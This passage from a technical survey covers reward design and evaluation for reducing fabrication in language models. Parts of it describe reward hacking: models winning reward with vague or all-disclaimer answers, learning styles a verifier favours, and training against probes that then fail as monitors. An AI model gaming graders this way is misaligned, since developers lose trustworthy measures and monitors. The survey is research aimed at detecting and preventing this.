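| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
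| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the worst answers, despite the best factual scores. In an early run, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term lowered the reward for such answers. The model the researchers present as their main result was trained without a detail term.

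Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone makes answers much shorter, but in this table the number of supported claims rose. The "+ 1" in their formula, which they added to avoid dividing by zero, may be part of the reason. It also lowers the scores of short answers, so 4 supported claims out of 4 earn 0.80, while 18 out of 20 earn 0.86.

Another model, trained with DPO, reached almost the same precision as the main model, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

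### All-or-nothing rewards

A stricter approach is to give the whole response a single score of 0 or 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call their version Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. A verifier checks the whole response against passages from the web, without splitting it into claims. The response earns 0 if the passages contradict any part of it, and 1 otherwise.

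The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on requests that people sent to OpenAI's chatbots. For comparison, they trained the same model with DPO, with a general quality score from a judge model, and with VeriScore, which rewards the share of supported claims. The error rate for long answers is the share of wrong claims. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it could say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures the general quality of responses.

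| Training | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| General quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On biographies, Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. It therefore removed about 16 wrong claims per biography on average.

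That is surprising, because the reward gives the model no reason to keep the correct claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 4 claims passes 81% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. An honest "I don't know" always earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. This is equivalent to setting the threshold t for short answers to 100%.

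The KL penalty and a limit on how long training runs keep the model answering. In one comparison, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative responses at a KL weight of 0.001, but not at 0.003. The successful run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001, so a weight that is safe in one set-up may not be safe in another. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any of ten ability tests fell by more than 10%. Because they report results on those same tests, the stable scores are somewhat weaker evidence that the model kept its abilities.

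On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the model went from about 20 right and 71 wrong answers per 100 questions to 18 right and 27 wrong. It abstained on the other 55.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, but theirs requires the evidence to support every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 points for a bare answer without further detail. Multiplying their figures for the number of claims and the share that were correct shows what the training did to Qwen3-4B:

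| Test | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (detailed questions on many topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

The model improved in both respects on biographies, where most of its claims had been wrong. On the other two tests, it had been mostly right before training, and it lost about three supported claims for each unsupported one it removed. That trade is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about three times as much harm as a true one does good. A second model, MiMo-7B, lost some supported claims on all three tests.

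The share of biographies without any unsupported claim rose from 5% to 44%, but this counts refusals as correct, and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the requests. Refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they tested the model without the instruction, it refused none of the unanswerable questions.

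It isn't clear that all-or-nothing scoring is better than partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that VeriScore, which gives partial credit, led to worse general answers, but Wang, Yang and colleagues got slightly higher claim accuracy when they rewarded the share of supported claims. I suspect the choice of verifier and the strength of the KL penalty matter at least as much.

### Rewarding the facts a model could have given

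Another way to prevent empty answers is to reward the model for including facts it is known to recall. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* with a method called KLCF. Before reinforcement learning, they sample eight responses to each question from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

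During reinforcement learning, the reward has three main parts:

- recall, the share of checklist facts that the response states correctly
- checklist precision, the share of correct statements among the checklist facts it addresses
- truthfulness, the average score from the truthfulness model over all claims in the response

Suppose the checklist has 20 facts. The short answer states 4 correctly and omits the rest, while the long answer gets 18 right and 2 wrong. If the truthfulness model makes no mistakes, the short answer scores 0.80 and the long one 0.90 under the weights that Li, Wang and colleagues preferred (1/4, 1/4 and 1/2).

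They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations of these parts. Precision and recall in the table come from LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles, and the win rate comes from LongFact.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
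| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Training with only the truthfulness reward made the model much more precise, but it gave far fewer of the facts it had learned. The checklist alone increased the number of facts it covered but slightly reduced its precision. The win rates are high partly because the comparison was with a weak baseline, a base model that had only ten examples in its prompt to show it how to respond.

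KLCF also scores responses faster and without searches. With parallel processing, scoring a response took about 2 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore. The preparation took 20 hours, but developers can reuse the checklists. However, the checklist contains only facts that appeared in eight samples and that Wikipedia supports, so the reward does little to encourage the model to share knowledge it rarely expresses.

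### How graders go wrong

The two all-or-nothing methods make opposite choices when the grader finds no evidence for or against a claim. Wang, Yang and colleagues instruct the verifier to label a sentence "unsupported" unless it can find a clear supporting excerpt. A response therefore earns no point if even one of its true claims is missing from the documents. If the documents lack evidence for 5% of true claims, an entirely true answer with 20 claims fails 64% of the time. Training then discourages the model from mentioning true but poorly documented facts.

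Binary RAR avoids this by penalising only contradictions, but an invented claim, such as a birthday for an obscure person, then passes if no document mentions the subject. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded training prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents. This helps keep the reward reliable but also removes some of the obscure subjects that models are most likely to fabricate about.

Disclaimers create another loophole. Wang, Yang and colleagues use verifier instructions that require no evidence for opinions, questions or disclaimers. A response made up entirely of disclaimers would therefore contain no unsupported sentences and could earn about 0.8, even after the deduction for lack of detail. By contrast, one false claim in an otherwise excellent report would reduce its reward to 0 or less. The reward doesn't measure whether the hedges are on the doubtful claims.

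Judges can also favour polished or elaborate writing. In one example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised a response's score from a general judge by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. That helps to explain why training on the judge's scores increased errors in long answers. When the researchers replaced Binary RAR's pass-or-fail verdict with the same verifier's factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly.

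Vaguer answers are harder to notice because each sentence is true. With the VeriScore reward, the model wrote more general descriptions and included correct but irrelevant information. To restore detail, Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded responses that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. They also tried rewarding the number of claims directly, which did increase it but gave the lowest accuracy of the rewards they compared.

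Before a long run, a developer should read samples of rewarded and unrewarded responses and have people check some of the verifier's decisions. The developer should count three kinds of decision separately: true claims that the verifier rejected, false claims that it passed, and responses that passed because they said almost nothing. A single accuracy figure would hide the differences between them.

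### Does training on a detector spoil it?

Optimising a model against a detector can teach the model to produce errors that the detector misses. The text then scores better without improving, and the developer can no longer rely on the detector for monitoring.

The simplest check on a grader that reads text is to score the trained model with a different grader. The Meta researchers used one set of models to extract and verify claims in training and another in testing. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a Qwen verifier and tested with OpenAI models. Wang, Yang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check biographies and LongFact answers, but on FACTS Grounding they used the same judge as in training. Most of the gains therefore remained under a different grader, so the models are unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of one verifier. The graders could still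 make the same mistakes, because they all use language models to compare claims with retrieved text. The Meta researchers acknowledge that nobody validated their results by hand.

A detector can also read the model's internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using a model's internal features as rewards for tasks without an answer key. Small probes that need little compute look for signs that a claim is fabricated, and reinforcement learning uses their output to train the model to avoid or correct such claims. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Self-Correction Cuts LLM Hallucinations 58%*, the method reduced hallucinations by 58% in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

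Goodfire claims in its summary of the work that the probe still works as a monitor after training. If that holds up, it is important evidence that a developer can use the same detector for both training and monitoring. But Goodfire is assessing its own method, and the claim covers only one probe and one training procedure.

A student project at Stanford had the opposite result. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A simple probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. When the students added the probe's output to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. So a detector can be very accurate on a model's ordinary output and still be a bad reward.

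The two results come from different models, tasks and training methods, so they don't contradict each other. It probably matters which network the probe reads. If it reads the model in training, updates can change the internal activity without making the text more accurate. If it reads a frozen copy that processes the same text, the model in training can influence the probe only through what it writes. In either case, a developer should keep some detectors out of the reward and use them only for testing.

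OpenAI's work on confessions, from December 2025, rewards a model's answer and its honesty about that answer separately. After its main answer, the model writes a report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions, and a grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it invented a source. This removes one incentive to conceal a fabrication, but the grader must still judge accurately whether the confession is true. A model also can't confess to an error it can't detect, such as a false birthday that it recalls as confidently as a true one.

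### Models that search and read documents

A model that can search documents may find facts missing from its parameters, but the search may also find nothing useful, or the model may misread what it finds. The two methods below still need an answer key during training, but they address how a model decides whether the evidence is good enough to answer, which matters just as much in writing a report.

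Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia over several steps. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a fixed reward, r, so the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above r. With r = 0.05, it should have answered almost every question. But when they trained it without demonstrations of searching, it abstained on 99.9% of them.

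GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed to the collapse, since it hides how small r is in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups are common before the model has learned to search. Fixed rewards did not cause the collapse in a model first fine-tuned on 5,000 demonstrations of successful searching.

Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a different abstention reward for each question. It first measures p, the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right, and treats any value below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then

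r = 1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A further adjustment lowers r when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when the model abstains less often. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with p = 0.05 but only 0.02 on one with p = 0.9. Leaving the adjustment aside, answering pays better than abstaining once p is above about 0.25. With γ = 1, that threshold is 0.5.

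These are averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts, for models that started from the demonstrations:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed, r = 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Training with AWA-RL produced 4 more right answers per 100 questions than training with the fixed reward, and almost the same number of wrong ones. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data had a much less predictable effect. When they made up 30% of the data, the model trained without demonstrations abstained on 52% of the test questions, while the one that started from demonstrations abstained on only 2%.

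Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, studied a simpler setting, in which the model receives five Wikipedia passages with each question and can't search for more. Their reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus half the Brier score of the model's confidence. Confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the response, so the model doesn't have to state it. A wrong answer earns about −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9, compared with −1.05 at 0.3.

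The reward for abstaining depends on the other rollouts for the same question. Suppose six of eight rollouts give an answer and two abstain. If only one of the six answers is right, the model's accuracy on this question is very likely below 50%, and each abstention earns +0.44. If five of the six are right, each abstention earns −0.44. The formula also accounts for the number of answers, so one wrong answer counts as weaker evidence of low accuracy than five.

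The table compares CalibraRL with TruthRL, which always gives 0 for abstaining. The percentages are calculated from the averages that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report across three question sets.

| Model | TruthRL: right / wrong / abstained | CalibraRL: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 42% / 20% / 37% | 36% / 14% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% / 23% / 39% | 40% / 19% / 41% |

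CalibraRL was better in both respects with Qwen. With Llama, it reduced right and wrong answers by about the same number, so it is preferable only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Here, too, the reward uses a signal that a developer might want for monitoring, since token probabilities can help identify doubtful answers. Training didn't appear to make this signal less reliable, as the average calibration error fell by 31% over the two models and three question sets. However, this measure covers only the questions a model answers. Abstaining on hard questions makes the remaining answers more accurate, which can reduce measured overconfidence even if the token probabilities are no more informative. Comparing the models on the same questions with abstention switched off would separate this effect from any real improvement in the probabilities.

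## Testing whether the model fabricates less

A developer who has trained a model to abstain needs to know whether it now fabricates less, and how much useful knowledge it no longer provides. The usual measures can give opposite results because they treat abstentions differently.

### Different scores for the same answers

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and abstains on 6. Model B gets 50 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 35.

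| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 57% | 50% |
| Error among answers | wrong / (right + wrong) | 39% | 23% |
| Share of non-correct responses that are wrong | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 86% | 30% |
| Right minus wrong | right − wrong | 20 | 35 |

A is more accurate, but B does better on the other three measures. If B were a retrained version of A, its developer could truthfully report that hallucinations had fallen by 41% (error rate among answers), 59% (number of wrong answers) or 65% (share of non-correct responses that are wrong).

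Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones gives the three-outcome score with an error penalty, λ, of 1. B has 7 fewer right answers but 22 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model if a wrong answer does more than about a third as much harm as a right one does good.

Model A's figures match those of a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a score of 20 on the company's factual test, AA-Omniscience, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. Its "hallucination rate", the company's name for the third measure in the table, was 86%. This means that when the model failed to give a right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. As bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) points out, it doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were false.

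The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If model A correctly answered one of the six questions it had skipped, its rate would rise from 86% to 88%, because its 37 wrong answers would be out of 42 non-correct responses instead of 43. Two OpenAI models show a similar pattern. In late 2025, GPT-5 at its "high" setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 gave only 37 wrong answers per 100 but had a higher hallucination rate.

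OpenAI's own example from September 2025 compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues give these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model still wasn't reliable, since 54% of the answers it gave were wrong. The comparison also can't show why the newer model's accuracy was lower. It may have known less, or it may have abstained on a few questions it would have got right.

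### What the main tests ask

AA-Omniscience consists mostly of questions that only a specialist could answer. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers ran trials on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough.

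The tested model can't search the web. The prompt asks for just the answer, without an explanation, and adds that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstained on everything would have scored 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. No model came close to abstaining on everything, as even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

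Other flaws matter more to someone testing a trained model. Because the questions are unusually hard, the results don't show how often a model fabricates in ordinary use. All the questions are in English, and GPT-5's wording may suit OpenAI's models. The grading rules can also count an imprecise answer as false. In one of the grader's examples, the right answer is software version "1.5.0", and the reply "1.5" counts as incorrect. In another, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two people, one of whom is correct, and the reply counts as not attempted. The test therefore gives no credit for a useful hedge, and the instruction to give just the answer discourages hedging.

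SimpleQA Verified is a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published it in 2025 after removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and dealing with questions whose sources disagreed. It is a cleaner test of memory than the original, but every question has a known answer, so it can't test how a model handles a question that nobody could answer. The questions are also public, so they may end up in training data.

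Its main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. This simplifies to

F = 2 × right / (all questions + right + wrong)

Model A has an F-score of 0.59 and model B 0.61, so the metric barely distinguishes them. Answering one more question adds an average of 2q to the numerator, where q is the probability of being correct, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever q is above F/2. To maximise its score, model B should therefore guess whenever it is more than about 30% sure, and a weak model with an F-score of 0.1 should guess whenever it is more than 5% sure. In OpenAI's comparison, the F-score rises only from 0.24 to 0.30 even though wrong answers fall by nearly two thirds. A developer who uses SimpleQA Verified should report the three outcomes separately.

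AbstentionBench covers questions that the other two leave out. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta built it in 2025 from 20 existing datasets. Some questions have no known answer, and others lack necessary information, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective judgement or depend on facts that have since changed. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science.

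The main result is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model could score 100% by abstaining on everything, so the test is informative only alongside results on answerable questions. Like SelfAware, it also mostly tests whether a model notices that something is wrong with the question, so a model could do well on it and still make up facts it doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

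### How the newest models score

On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the best score rose from 4.8 in the original paper to 44 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis then dropped questions that had become too easy and launched version 1.1 in October. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The table combines the April results with later ones from Artificial Analysis for early September (*AA-Omniscience*) and the start of November (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The numbers of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, accuracies and hallucination rates. Two models have only a range, based on their score and their absence from the top three on the other two measures. "Other" includes partially correct answers as well as abstentions, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

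| Date and version | Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, v1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| April, v1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 |
| April, v1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| September, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| September, v1 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 50–65 | 6–21 | – | 44 |
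| November, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| November, v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 54–66 | 6–18 | – | 48 |
| November, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads. It gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are labelled "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model can answer some of the questions, so they may describe a combination of models.

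Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate in November, at 4%. It wasn't among the top three by score, so it got no more than about half of the questions right. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have abstained on nearly all the rest. Abstaining that reliably is an achievement, but a user would rarely get an answer from the model.

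Scores from different dates need to be compared carefully because both the questions and the grading have changed. Artificial Analysis says that removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 3 points higher on the new version. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed how it grades AA-Omniscience and some other tests, which raised scores slightly. Small differences between the September and November rows are therefore weak evidence about the models. Developers training on the questions is less of a concern, because only a sample is public and, across 86 models, the average score on public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on private ones.

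Developers also publish their own results, usually on different questions. According to bb.lv, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and reported the results in the model's system card. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were correct 23% more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but the number of factual errors in its replies fell by only 3%. The two results can be consistent if GPT-5.5 makes more claims in each reply. OpenAI warns that these conversations are not typical of how people use ChatGPT. They may also make any new model seem more improved than it is, because OpenAI chose them for errors that earlier models had made.

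### Changing the tests that developers compete on

A separate hallucination test may have little influence if the best-known tests still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks in their 2025 preprint and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate responses on a scale, and its instructions could still lead that model to rate an honest abstention below a helpful-sounding answer with errors in it. Since right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy, developers who want to top these rankings have a reason to train models that guess. The researchers chose the ten tests themselves and had an argument to make, but their list includes several that developers routinely quote when they launch a model.

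Their remedy is to change the existing tests and state the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call open-rubric evaluation. They published the full proposal in *Nature* in April 2026. Suppose model B has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of its 100 questions, 56% on another 25 and 20% on the remaining 35. The table shows what a model with this knowledge should do at three penalties, and how A and B would score if they ignored the stated rule and answered as before.

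| Stated penalty λ | Best policy: right / wrong / abstained | Best score | Model B's score | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 / 43 / 0 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
| 1 | 50 / 15 / 35 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 36 / 4 / 60 | 24 | 5 | −54 |

Neither model does well at every penalty. B abstains too often when errors carry no penalty and answers too often when each error loses 3 points. A test with a single hidden penalty wouldn't show this, because it can't distinguish a model that adjusts to the penalty from one that happens to suit it.

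The paper's main experiments apply the idea to SimpleQA. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, describes running four leading models on all 4,326 questions under different instructions about when to abstain. The code grades the answers with a standard SimpleQA prompt and estimates whether the differences could be due to chance. This design is better than comparing o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini because a model's knowledge stays the same across instructions, so any change in its wrong answers must come from how it decides whether to answer.

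Such a test measures two abilities together, knowing which answers are doubtful and connecting that doubt with a penalty written in the prompt. A user who asks for caution needs both. But a model may have only the first, as the 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested seemed to, and a low score would then be weak evidence about its knowledge. The result at λ = 0 measures knowledge separately.

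A more serious worry is that developers could train models to respond to the wording of the rule. Users rarely state a penalty, so a model could do well on the test and still guess in ordinary conversations. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw a version of this when their trained model stopped refusing unanswerable questions once they removed the instruction to say "I don't know". An open-rubric test therefore needs a control with the same questions and no stated rule.

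Scoring models under several penalties makes them hard to rank, because three penalties can produce three different winners and most leaderboards report one number. Averaging the results still requires deciding how much each penalty should count. Using a single penalty for every wrong answer also means that a wrong county in an old court case counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

Adoption so far is partial. AA-Omniscience penalises errors, and Jackson and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint as a reason. But they tell the model only that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, not that a wrong answer loses 1 point. A cautious model that abstains when it is 70% sure is following that instruction sensibly, but it scores lower on average than if it had answered.

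AA-Omniscience is now part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking that combines many tests. The Decoder reported that version 4.0 of the index added it and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in the survey. In version 5.0.1, from late 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and the hallucination rate for another 5%. Out of those 15 points, model A would get 6.4 and model B 8.5, so the model that abstains now scores higher.

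However, the formula would give model A no net credit for correctly answering one of the questions it had skipped. The model would gain 0.1 points for accuracy but lose 0.1 because its hallucination rate would rise. Another part of the index, a shortened version of the difficult general test Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% and still scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis also runs a stricter test of legal work outside the index. A document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is closer to how a law firm would judge the work, but the test gives no credit for abstaining either.

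### An acceptance procedure

A developer should choose the error penalty and write down the pass marks before training starts, because it is easy to find a flattering measure afterwards. They should not use the test questions for training or for choosing which checkpoint to keep. They should test the original and trained models with the same prompts, reasoning setting and grader. If the grader has changed since the original model was tested, they should regrade that model's answers with the new one.

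Using more questions also makes the measured error rate more precise. If a model gets 15% of 100 questions wrong, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about 2.

The procedure begins by measuring forced-answer accuracy and coverage on known facts, both of which are also useful during training. Suppose model B, the trained version of model A, gets about 57 right when forced to answer. It has then lost little or no knowledge, and only 7 of the 35 answers it had withheld were right, so at λ = 1 it was correct to abstain on them as a group. If it gets 75 right when forced, 25 of those 35 answers were right and it is far too cautious. If it gets only 50 right, it has probably lost knowledge in training. However, a model that has learned to abstain may also guess carelessly when forced, so the developer should try several wordings of the instruction before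 concluding that it has lost knowledge.

To measure coverage, the developer can use questions that the original model answered correctly ten times out of ten, but even the original model will get some of them wrong if asked again. A model with only a 74% chance of answering a question correctly still has about a 5% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so the developer should sample the original model again to get a fair baseline. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google DeepMind's test, Humanity's First Exam, measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and that the leading model scored 92.4%. One right answer to an easy question is therefore weak evidence that a model will always get it right.

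The developer should pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one that looks similar. For example, a problem with a missing number can be paired with the complete problem, and a question with a false premise with one whose premise is true. The developer should report the abstention rate for both groups, since a model that has only learned to abstain more often will do so on both. AbstentionBench has many unanswerable questions. The test set should also include ordinary questions about facts the model is very unlikely to know. Invented people are useful here because any birthday the model gives for them is a fabrication, so the grader needs no answer key. Half of the prompts should not mention abstaining.

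A model can pass all these tests on familiar subjects and fail on others, so the developer should leave at least one subject out of training. Model rankings varied by subject in the original AA-Omniscience results. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. The public sample of the original test has about 600 questions, or roughly 100 per field if the six fields are equally large. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is too few for reliable results in a single field, so the developer will need to write or buy more.

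Long answers need their own test, because a model that abstains properly on short questions may still invent details in a report. The developer should count the supported and unsupported claims in each answer, as well as the share supported, and should include follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes one such test, HalluHard, which European researchers released in early 2026. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. The best system at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, and in about 60% without search.

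HalluHard also checks whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of claims that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Checking only that each source existed would have missed most of the remaining errors.

The last step is to check the grader. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognise every false statement. The best models he used as graders reached an F1 score of 0.93 at finding known hallucinations. If missed fabrications and false alarms were about equally common, these graders missed about 7 in every 100 fabrications, and about 7 in every 100 statements they flagged were not fabrications. This result is encouraging, but a single biography is a narrow test.

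Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3% of right answers. Model A has 57 right answers, so this adds fewer than 2 false errors to its 37 wrong answers. For a model like Gemini 4 Carbon, with about 59 right and 5 wrong, the same grader's mistakes could account for more than a third of the recorded errors. People should therefore check a random sample of the responses given each verdict (right, wrong and abstained), without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If the gap between the two versions is no larger than the grader's error rate, people should grade every response on which the versions differ.
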